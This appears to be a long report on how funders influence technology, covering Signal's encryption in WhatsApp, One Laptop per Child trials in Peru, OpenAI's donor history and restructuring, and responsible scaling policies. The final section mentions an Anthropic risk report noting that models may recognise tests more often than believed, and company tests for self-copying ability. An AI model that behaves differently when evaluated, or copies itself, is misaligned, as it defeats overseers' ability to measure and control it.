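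An early success showed how much default settings matter. The makers of CyanogenMod, an alternative version of Android, built TextSecure's encryption into their standard texting app. The Open Technology Fund's *Project Updates* reports that 10 million people got the encryption this way, compared with 500,000 who had downloaded TextSecure themselves.

WhatsApp brought the protocol to many more people. In November 2014, *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (moxie0, 2014) announced that the latest WhatsApp release for Android already contained the protocol. The two teams then extended it to group chats, attachments and calls, and to seven phone platforms. They finished on 5 April 2016, when WhatsApp had over a billion monthly users, according to *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016). Once a user's WhatsApp app detected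 that a contact's app could encrypt, it would not send that contact anything unencrypted.

The Knight and Open Technology Fund grants total about $3.4 million, or a third of a cent per WhatsApp user. That excludes the Shuttleworth grant and the work of WhatsApp's own engineers, whose time may have cost more than the protocol did.

### Why WhatsApp used it and Messenger hesitated

WhatsApp's engineers could start from code that already worked on millions of phones. They also had a strong ally in WhatsApp's co-founder Brian Acton, who met Marlinspike in 2013 while WhatsApp was working with him on encryption. Edward Snowden revealed that same year how much American intelligence agencies could collect, and Ermoshina and Musiani describe how his revelations made encryption a public concern.

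Encryption also cost WhatsApp little revenue. *How WhatsApp is pushing to protect its users privacy* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) notes in a photo caption that its other founder, Jan Koum, had confirmed the app would be free. WhatsApp also carried no advertising at the time, so none of its sales depended on reading messages. Facebook, which had bought WhatsApp in 2014, did give up the option of using message contents to target advertisements. According to the Signal Technology Foundation, Acton later left the company over its use of customer data and targeted advertising, so the decision to encrypt might have been harder a few years on.

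Facebook's other messaging app, Messenger, is a useful comparison because it had the same owner as WhatsApp and used the same code. Alec Muffett led the engineers who added encryption to it in 2015 and 2016. Muffett recalls in *On the Pros and Cons of the Signal Protocol for End-to-End Encryption* that the head of Messenger worried about looking worse than WhatsApp and a rival called Telegram, and wanted a "tickbox", an optional mode like Telegram's that would satisfy the marketing department. The head of Messenger also wanted the team to write its own cryptography, which he thought would be quicker. Muffett refused, and the team used WhatsApp's code and brought in people from Signal to advise.

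Muffett won the argument about code but didn't get encryption turned on by default. Signal confirmed that Facebook had installed the protocol properly, but people had to turn it on for each conversation. Google's Allo app also made encryption optional. Messenger made it the default only years later, after Mark Zuckerberg had ordered the whole company to move towards it.

WhatsApp would probably have added some kind of encryption without the grants, because it was interested by 2013 and had a competitor that already offered it. Judging by Messenger, that encryption might have used weaker homemade cryptography or been a setting that few people turned on. So the grants probably affected the quality of the encryption more than whether it existed. Acton deserves much of the credit for making encryption the default.

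The direction Signal set has largely lasted, and WhatsApp still encrypts messages by default. The protocol doesn't stop a company from keeping records of who writes to whom, but Signal's own app keeps almost none. When a grand jury demanded a user's data in 2016, Open Whisper Systems could supply only the times the person had joined and last connected. Keeping this stricter app running required more money, and in 2018 Acton provided an initial $50 million, nearly 15 times the two grants combined.

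### The $100 laptop

Nicholas Negroponte, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, announced One Laptop per Child at Davos in January 2005. He wanted to give poor children a $100 laptop they could use to teach themselves and each other. The nonprofit began with $20 million and expected to ship 100–150 million laptops by the end of 2007.

One Laptop per Child's computer, the XO, suited rural schools. It used little power, kept out dirt and had a screen that children could read in bright sunlight. But it cost $199, not including training, repairs or support (Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, 2009, *One laptop per child*). Brazil, Libya and Nigeria were each expected to buy a million, but none did. By the third quarter of 2008 the manufacturer, Quanta, had made 370,500. Sales later improved, and governments and donors had distributed more than two million by 2012. At about $200 each, those laptops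 cost some $400 million, about 20 times the $20 million that started the project.

The computer industry first ridiculed the XO and then competed with it. Intel's chairman called it a gadget, but in 2006 Intel brought out its own small laptop for poor countries, the Classmate. Intel donated some machines and teacher training, which helped persuade Libya to choose the Classmate. Microsoft offered schools Windows, a version of Office and educational programs for $3 a copy. Both companies had a lot to lose, because the XO used a processor from Intel's rival and the free Linux operating system instead of Windows.

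In 2007 the Taiwanese firm Asustek released the Eee PC, a small, cheap laptop that sold over 300,000 units in four months. Other manufacturers followed, and in 2008 people bought 10 million of these "netbooks". Many early buyers were people in Europe and the United States who wanted a second computer for browsing the web.

Sources disagree about how much credit One Laptop per Child deserves for netbooks. Kraemer and colleagues think Asustek was responding to the project's success in designing a laptop for under $200, and The Christian Science Monitor's *More computer brands chase the '$100 laptop'* also described the commercial machines as following the project's example. *The Wired effect* (2009), a blog post by someone who had bought small, cheap computers for about a decade, calls this a good story that is "not quite true". British, Japanese and Taiwanese firms had sold such machines long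 before the XO, though they weren't popular in the United States.

The blogger is right that the project didn't invent the cheap small computer. But Intel and Asustek acted soon after Negroponte's announcement, and Asustek launched its machine around when Quanta began mass production of the XO, so the publicity and the prototype must have mattered more than sales. Since flash memory and low-power chips were getting cheaper anyway, the project may have brought netbooks forward by a year or two, but nobody has a good way to measure this.

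### What the laptops did for children in Peru

Peru bought about 902,000 XOs, more than any other country. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, tested their effect in a final sample of 319 rural primary schools. They used a lottery to decide which schools would get laptops, so that the two groups would otherwise be similar. After about 15 months, they compared the 209 schools that got a laptop for every pupil and teacher with the 110 that didn't.

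| | Schools given laptops | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per pupil | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Pupils who used a computer at school in the past week | 82% | 26% |
| Pupils who used one at home in the past week | 42% | 4% |

Children used the laptops but didn't do better in mathematics or language. The difference in average scores was 0.003 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary), which is practically zero. The margin of error was about 0.11 either way, so the trial couldn't exclude a small benefit. On three tests of general thinking skills, pupils with laptops were ahead by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly five months of normal development. This could have been chance, since a gap that large would turn up about 7% of the time if the laptops had no effect.

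The laptops had no software that taught the mathematics or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on how to use them in lessons. Hardly any of the schools had internet access. Pupils spent much of their time on the laptops playing games, listening to music, making recordings and word processing. Each machine held about 200 books, but they didn't read more. Some head teachers kept the laptops at school because the government wouldn't replace broken or stolen ones.

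Schools might need more than 15 months to learn to use computers well, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, followed a separate group of 531 schools from the same lottery, using records up to 2019. An earlier draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), lists 296 schools with the programme and 235 without.

The longer study, which was more precise, ruled out an improvement of more than 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade test scores. The share of pupils who moved up to the next grade each year fell by one percentage point. Pupils were no more likely to finish school or enrol at university. Tests in 2013 found no gain in thinking skills, so the hopeful result from the first trial didn't hold up. Some comparison schools received laptops from 2011 onwards, which could hide a benefit, but the results were the same in the earlier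 years, when the gap in access was larger.

There is little evidence from other countries that Peru's results were unusually poor. Cristia and colleagues cite a study of 27 schools in Uruguay that found better scores in both subjects, and a small pilot in Nepal where language scores fell. Neither study assigned schools at random. A later study in Uruguay found no effect on how many pupils finished high school or went on to higher education.

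Negroponte said in 2007 that the project was "not about training teachers". Peru did plan a 40-hour course for teachers. Those in the programme were much more likely than other teachers to have had some training, but in 2013 their digital skills were no better. Pupils became better at using the XO but hardly any better at using other computers.

### Copying the part that matters

Firms are more likely to copy a prototype faithfully when the part they want can't work without the part its builder cares about. Netbook makers wanted a small, cheap computer, and they could copy that without the XO's learning software or its plans for rural schools. WhatsApp could have copied Signal's call screens or its name for the feature, but without the protocol it would have had no encryption.

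Peru's schools had the original XO and it did not achieve its purpose there, so even a perfect copy would not have either. WhatsApp told its users that they "don't have to do a thing" to encrypt a message (quoted in Gruber, 2016), whereas the laptop needed teachers to change how they taught. Experts could also inspect Signal's code before a billion people relied on it, while governments bought hundreds of thousands of XOs before anyone had run a large trial. A funder whose product depends on people changing their habits should pay for a large trial first.

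Builders who want a firm to copy their work faithfully should therefore provide evidence that the important feature works and a version the firm can add to its product without years of effort. They should also give outsiders a way to check the copy, as Signal's staff did for Messenger. But Messenger had all of this and still left encryption off by default for years. The firm must also have a reason to make the feature standard despite the drawbacks, or someone with Acton's authority who will insist on it.

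### An AI feature that people use less

Frontier labs copy startups' products and have adopted safety practices that nonprofits proposed, so a demonstration can influence them. It would be harder to get them to adopt a feature that would make people use AI less.

Suppose a funder pays for a new feature in an office assistant. When an employee keeps asking for help with the same kind of task, such as checking a budget, the assistant offers to teach her to do it herself. A trial finds that employees make fewer mistakes and use the assistant 20% less. Before the change, the lab earns $30 a month from each employee and spends $10 on computing. The effect on its profit depends on how it charges.

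| Per employee per month | Flat subscription | Payment by use |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | stays at $30 | falls from $30 to $24 |
| Computing cost | falls from $10 to $8 | falls from $10 to $8 |
| Left for the lab | rises from $20 to $22 | falls from $20 to $16 |

With a flat subscription, the feature makes money unless more than about 9% of subscribers cancel because they need the assistant less. A lab that charges by use would need 25% more users to break even, so it would probably make the feature optional, as Messenger did. Employees in a hurry would mostly leave it off, so the lab could advertise the feature while losing very little revenue.

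The lab could also weaken the feature later, perhaps by offering lessons less often, and users couldn't check for this the way WhatsApp users can check their encryption by comparing a 60-digit code. The funder could publish a test for customers to run after each update that measures how often the assistant offers to teach and whether employees still learn.

Better evidence alone is unlikely to persuade a lab to accept a 20% cut in profit per user. But the employer in this example saves $6 a month per employee and gets more careful work, so a large employer could require in its contract that the feature be on by default. This works only if the employer wants to keep its staff, since one that plans to replace them with agents has no reason to pay for their lessons.

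The funder could also start with a lab that sells flat subscriptions, or a new company with little usage to lose. Messenger's managers took encryption seriously once Telegram and WhatsApp had it. If employers began choosing an assistant because it trained their staff, labs that charge by use would have to weigh the cost of the feature against the cost of losing those customers.

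## OpenAI: a laboratory that began on donations

Funders who can't persuade a frontier lab to copy their ideas can try starting their own lab. OpenAI began that way in 2015, as a charity whose founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Donors gave it about $133 million. It has since become one of the largest AI companies, and its early donors have very little say in what it does.

### A billion pledged, $133 million received

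In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised research free from the need to make a profit. Its researchers would publish their work, and it would share any patents with the world. It also wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", an aim that many builders of augmentation tools would share today. Nine backers, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud division, had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

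The $1 billion figure was partly for show. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He offered to cover whatever the others didn't give. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and the other donors gave more than $90 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy* reports that tax filings up to 2021 show total donations of $133.2 million, with nothing from YC Research, one of the nine backers. That total is about 13% of the amount announced.

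The donations were still enough to hire leading researchers. Brockman offered jobs to ten of them at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Many of them worried about the dangers of AI, so the charity's mission made up for part of the difference in pay.

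At first the founders also thought they could manage without enormous computers. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that big computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. If that had stayed true, donors might have paid for the whole project.

### The year the sums stopped working

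By early 2017 the founders had come to think that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do practically any intellectual task, would take billions of dollars a year. They and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of CEO. When the others refused, he suggested merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

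Musk stopped his regular gifts during these talks, and Reid Hoffman covered salaries instead. Musk later testified that he had been giving $5 million a quarter and paying $3 million a year in rent for the main office, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. Altman testified that losing this money left OpenAI very short of cash. OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

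OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes on a conversation with Musk in November 2017. The notes became evidence in court. Musk complained that he had expected to be one donor among many but was supplying 70% of the cash, while people whose names were on the website had given nothing. He predicted that donors would flee when they heard that OpenAI wanted to raise $10 billion. OpenAI chose which notes to publish while Musk was suing it, so they may not be a fair selection. But the tax filings support his complaint about the missing donors. The founders considered selling a new cryptocurrency to raise the money, then dropped the idea. Musk left the board in February 2018.

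### Thirty million dollars and a seat on the board

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

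Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, and it expected that effect to come more from its relationship with OpenAI than from the research its money would fund. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a leading lab would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs most likely to have that influence. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage research on alignment and future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also thought that being close to a leading lab would help it respond to events it couldn't predict.

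Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made the partnership easier to arrange, and may have made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially.

Some people objected at the time. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman thought OpenAI would draw money and attention away from groups working directly on aligning superintelligence, and pointed out that those groups had received smaller grants.

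Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extremely important, but it is much harder to tell whether the board seat did any good. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. But Moskovitz wasn't sure what he could legally disclose, and added that it is hard to know what difference any one board member makes. Open Philanthropy had planned to judge the grant partly by whether it led to concrete changes at OpenAI, and outsiders still can't check whether it did.

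Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic with her brother and others. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

### A company inside a charity

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money while the charity's board stayed in charge (OpenAI, 2019). It capped investors' returns, with first-round investors limited to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the charity. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI had about 100 employees and wrote that it was developing new technology, "not commercial products".

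Four months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, about seven and a half times as much as all the donors ever gave. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out that OpenAI was founded less than four years earlier to oppose giant corporations controlling powerful technology. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3, whose code it kept secret. It released ChatGPT in November 2022.

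The charity's board still had the legal power to dismiss the company's CEO. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors, including Toner, removed Altman because they thought he hadn't been candid with them. Microsoft then offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him, including Toner, lost their seats.

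The directors controlled the charity, but Microsoft supplied the computers and the staff could leave. The directors also handled Altman's dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale later found that they had acted within their broad discretion but had rushed, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct didn't require his removal, according to *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. A better-prepared board might have won over more of the staff, but it would still have needed computers from Microsoft or another supplier right away.

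### Who owns what since 2025

OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a letter that May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission against intense competition from for-profit companies. It also argued that free access to ChatGPT spread the benefits of AI widely.

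According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares, with no cap on profits.

Whether this was a good deal for the charity depends on how much the company eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps had limited everyone else to $100 billion in total. If the company paid out $100 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the old rules, but would get $26 billion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the charity would have received $900 billion under the old rules, compared with $260 billion now. The foundation also has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap. So the charity gets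 more money in ordinary cases, but gave up much of its claim if the company becomes extremely successful, which is the case the caps were designed for.

OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), emphasises in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit foundation remains in control and has become one of the best-funded charities ever. The foundation's stake in the company was worth nearly 1,000 times what donors had given, though it has so far given little of this away. It can still appoint and replace all the company's directors. However, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026) points out that all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be overruling themselves if the foundation overruled the company. Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, is now one of the foundation's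 directors.

Musk sued to undo the change, accusing OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust. In 2025 he also led a $97.4 billion offer for the charity's assets, which the board rejected. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains.

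Musk is an awkward example of a betrayed donor, because he had wanted a for-profit version of OpenAI himself and now owns a rival, xAI, but his testimony is still a useful warning. He admitted that no contract set terms for his gifts and that he had relied on OpenAI's stated mission and corporate charter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). A donor who wants a lab to remain a charity should put that in writing before the lab needs more money than donors can give.

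### An offer of $100 million

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on Discord who were angry that OpenAI had kept GPT-3 closed and decided to build an open alternative. It became a nonprofit in early 2023. A prominent venture capitalist later offered to raise $100 million for it, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Its director, Stella Biderman, refused. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations still ask how they can know she won't "pull an OpenAI".

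The refusal has limited what EleutherAI can do. It no longer tries to build the largest open models, because other groups have far more money, and companies have hired away its staff at three or four times their pay. It now studies how AI systems make decisions, maintains datasets that many other researchers use, and advises on policy. EleutherAI has kept the direction its founders wanted by choosing work that costs less than $3 million a year.

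The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a closer comparison in size. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started it a year before OpenAI with a similar mission and endowed it with $125 million. It is still a nonprofit and now makes tools such as one that detects illegal fishing. Ai2 had about as much charitable money as OpenAI but never became a frontier lab, so donations alone can't explain OpenAI's rise. OpenAI also bet heavily on larger models and then accepted commercial money to pay for them.

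### Buying a voice as an investor

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, tried to influence labs by owning part of them. He put more than $100 million into over 100 startups to "displace money that doesn't care", he told Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, but his fund's stake of about 1% gave him little power, and Google bought the company in 2014. It is less clear whether he gave money to OpenAI. OpenAI (2018) welcomed him as a new donor, but Semafor reports that he offered to support its safety research and never put money in.

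In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. He was glad that a safety-focused lab would exist but worried that another competitor would speed up the AI race. He turned down a board seat because it would have conflicted with his work for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic didn't sign the institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models.

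Tallinn's money was probably easy to replace. He thinks Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, and investors have since given the company far more. An investor in his position does at least earn a return if the lab succeeds, and can spend it on safety grants.

### Would Google have done it anyway?

There is a good case that the donations to OpenAI sped up the whole field. They paid for most of its early work, including GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, a month before it announced the company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, from October 2025, Moskovitz said that people who thought releasing GPT-2 was dangerous mainly feared it would be "the starting gun" for a race. Three of today's competing labs grew at least partly out of the charity: OpenAI itself; Anthropic,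 which former OpenAI employees later founded; and xAI, which Musk founded after falling out with OpenAI.

Tallinn blames this competition for ruining an earlier plan to make AI safe. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in April 2026 that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead, then slow down and work on safety. Once OpenAI existed, and then Anthropic and xAI, no lab was far enough ahead to do that. The plan may have been too optimistic, since it relied on Google letting DeepMind stop.

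The counterargument is that Google already had most of what it needed to continue without OpenAI, including the money, chips and researchers. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017. Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 and opened another, Bard, to the public in March 2023, only four months after ChatGPT came out.

But Google rushed Bard out because of ChatGPT, so we can't tell from those four months how long it would have waited otherwise. Google earns its money from search, so it had reasons to be careful with a chatbot that made things up. Anthropic had a chatbot ready and held it back too, but Anthropic might not have existed without OpenAI, so its chatbot is poor evidence of what would have happened without those donations.

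The donations probably brought the race forward by a year or two. A decade seems implausible because Google already had a working chatbot in 2021. Even one year is a large effect for $133 million, though Microsoft's billions account for much of it. Most of the donors were not trying to speed up the race.

The effect of any single donor is smaller and harder to estimate. Moskovitz thinks OpenAI would almost certainly have started without Open Philanthropy's $30 million. He thinks it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company earlier. He even hopes the grant slowed AI down.

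Someone who argued with him compared ambitious AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With $133 million, OpenAI could make 133 draws, and the chance of at least one breakthrough would be 1 − 0.99^133, or 73.7%. Without the grant, it could make only 103 draws, and the chance would fall to 64.5%. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how a grant can speed up a lab that would have existed anyway.

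The calculation assumes that nobody would have replaced the $30 million. Moskovitz suggests that OpenAI's original backers might have given more, since they had pledged up to $1 billion. That seems doubtful, because most of the pledge never arrived and OpenAI missed its 2018 fundraising target by half. It is more plausible that investors would have replaced the money. If they would have invested a year or two earlier without the grant, its main effect may have been to keep OpenAI a pure charity for a little longer.

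### What the donors think now

Musk is the most openly bitter. In 2023 he complained that OpenAI had become a closed company that Microsoft effectively controlled, which was "not what I intended at all" (Fortune, 2023). Moskovitz is more ambivalent. He told Stratechery that funding a lab, even by paying for safety research, may also help create dangerous capabilities, and that he still hasn't resolved this tension. He also said he had come to appreciate how strongly capitalist forces shape AI development.

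"Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor in 2023, though he still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab. By 2026 he felt he had less and less of a voice there as the company grew. He praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its Mythos model, but told Hsu that he had played no direct part in the decision and didn't think he could force any of the companies to do anything. Even so, he isn't convinced the world would be better if he had refused to invest.

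Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, so he is still trying to influence a frontier lab from the inside. His old organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, puts more emphasis on outside pressure. Alexander Berger, who runs it, told Smith that creating guardrails for AI is a natural role for philanthropy, because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves.

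## Responsible scaling policies: a nonprofit's proposal adopted by AI companies

The best-known guardrails that a small organisation has designed for AI companies are responsible scaling policies, proposed in September 2023 by ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In such a policy, a company states in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, and promises to pause if its models gain those abilities before the safeguards are adequate. Twelve companies have published similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. But in February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy, dropped its promise to pause.

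### When a model could help make a biological weapon

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* asks a developer to name the abilities its present safeguards couldn't handle, list the safeguards that matter, and test its models often enough to catch warning signs. If a model gains one of those abilities before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops making its models more capable until they are. Outsiders should be able to check that the developer does all this.

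One of its examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The company would need to prevent anyone, including its own staff, from getting that help from the model. It would also need to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because a thief could run the model without the company's restrictions.

| Can the company block misuse? | Can it prevent theft? | What it does |
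|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Releases the model and keeps developing |
| No | Yes | Doesn't use the model, even internally |
| Yes | No | Secures the weights as well as it can, and builds no more models with this ability until its security is good enough |
| No | No | Both of the above restrictions apply |

ARC Evals hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who fear a catastrophe and to people who think it's too early to worry, because AI development would continue until tests found a dangerous ability and then halt.

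The bargain depends on accurate tests, and ARC Evals warned that the science was very new. Anthropic later ran into this problem with biology. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but these results don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had already applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, including programs called classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers.

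The 2023 proposal also had an exception that in some cases let a developer continue its work if it thought rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else to stop them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

### Twelve policies and three sets of rules

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. OpenAI's version has two levels. Models at the "High" level need strong safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level also need them during development.

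At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison, found twelve published policies by that December. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for withholding a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's were among the four that set no conditions for a halt.

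Anthropic's CEO says recruiting helps such practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious reason to believe in his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because labs compete so hard for researchers.

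Governments then turned parts of the idea into rules. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has a similar publishing requirement and takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The EU's Code of Practice, which fills in the details of its AI Act, asks companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who graded the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, observe that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable.

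The laws make it harder for companies to ignore their published promises, but leave them a lot of freedom over what to promise. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets its thresholds, but leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so it can weaken its responsible scaling policy without necessarily changing what the law requires of it.

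### Who thought of it

METR, formerly ARC Evals, says it introduced the concept of responsible scaling policies, but Anthropic's policy took effect a week before ARC Evals published its proposal on 26 September 2023. The two organizations had probably been talking before then, since ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting several parties and linked to a post by Anthropic.

The proposal credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Christiano and Karnofsky had come to know some of Anthropic's founders well when those founders were at OpenAI, and Karnofsky had married one of them. In 2026, Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that removed the promise to pause.

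Christiano and ARC Evals probably deserve most of the credit for the design, while Anthropic showed other companies that a lab could adopt it. Personal ties must have helped, since a group without friends at a frontier lab might have written the same document and waited years for anyone to try it.

The proposal's main cost was staff time. Even if 20 people had spent a year on it at $500,000 each, the total would have been $10 million, less than a tenth of what donors gave OpenAI. The companies paid for the more expensive work of testing models and building the safeguards.

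Some kind of safety policy would probably have appeared without ARC Evals. By September 2023, a British minister and a California state senator were already discussing responsible scaling, and several companies had told the White House that they would test whether their models could copy themselves. ARC Evals may have influenced some of this. Its clearest contribution was to tie test results to required responses. Without that link, companies might well have published principles so broad that nobody could show a company had broken them.

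Anthropic's policy was specific enough that the company could identify violations. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses that it found in 2024 on its page of policy updates. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and loosened some of the requirements.

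### The promise to pause

Anthropic previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops this description and separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Protecting model weights from the best-equipped attackers, such as foreign governments, is now among the recommendations.

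Anthropic's stated reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one and needs five months to secure its next model. If it stops alone, it will be two months behind when it starts again. If both have to stop until their models are secure, the careful developer keeps its lead.

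Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one. The American government had also come to care more about competitiveness than safety. And a company might not be able to build some of the strictest safeguards without government help.

The old promise had exceptions that made it weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how they changed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from 2024, extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions set strict requirements that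 Anthropic could relax if rivals did less, whereas the current policy starts with looser requirements and promises more only in certain conditions.

Two of those conditions still commit Anthropic to a delay. If it has a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It must also wait if every rival with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. The policy says that Anthropic will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

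### What Anthropic offered instead

Version 3.0 added two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic isn't strictly bound to meet but promises to grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

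Williams and Freund, who wrote about the change for the research organisation GovAI, disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A lab that stopped work because its model was too dangerous would get far more attention from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than a report that admits high risk and defends the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse, without adding anything in return.

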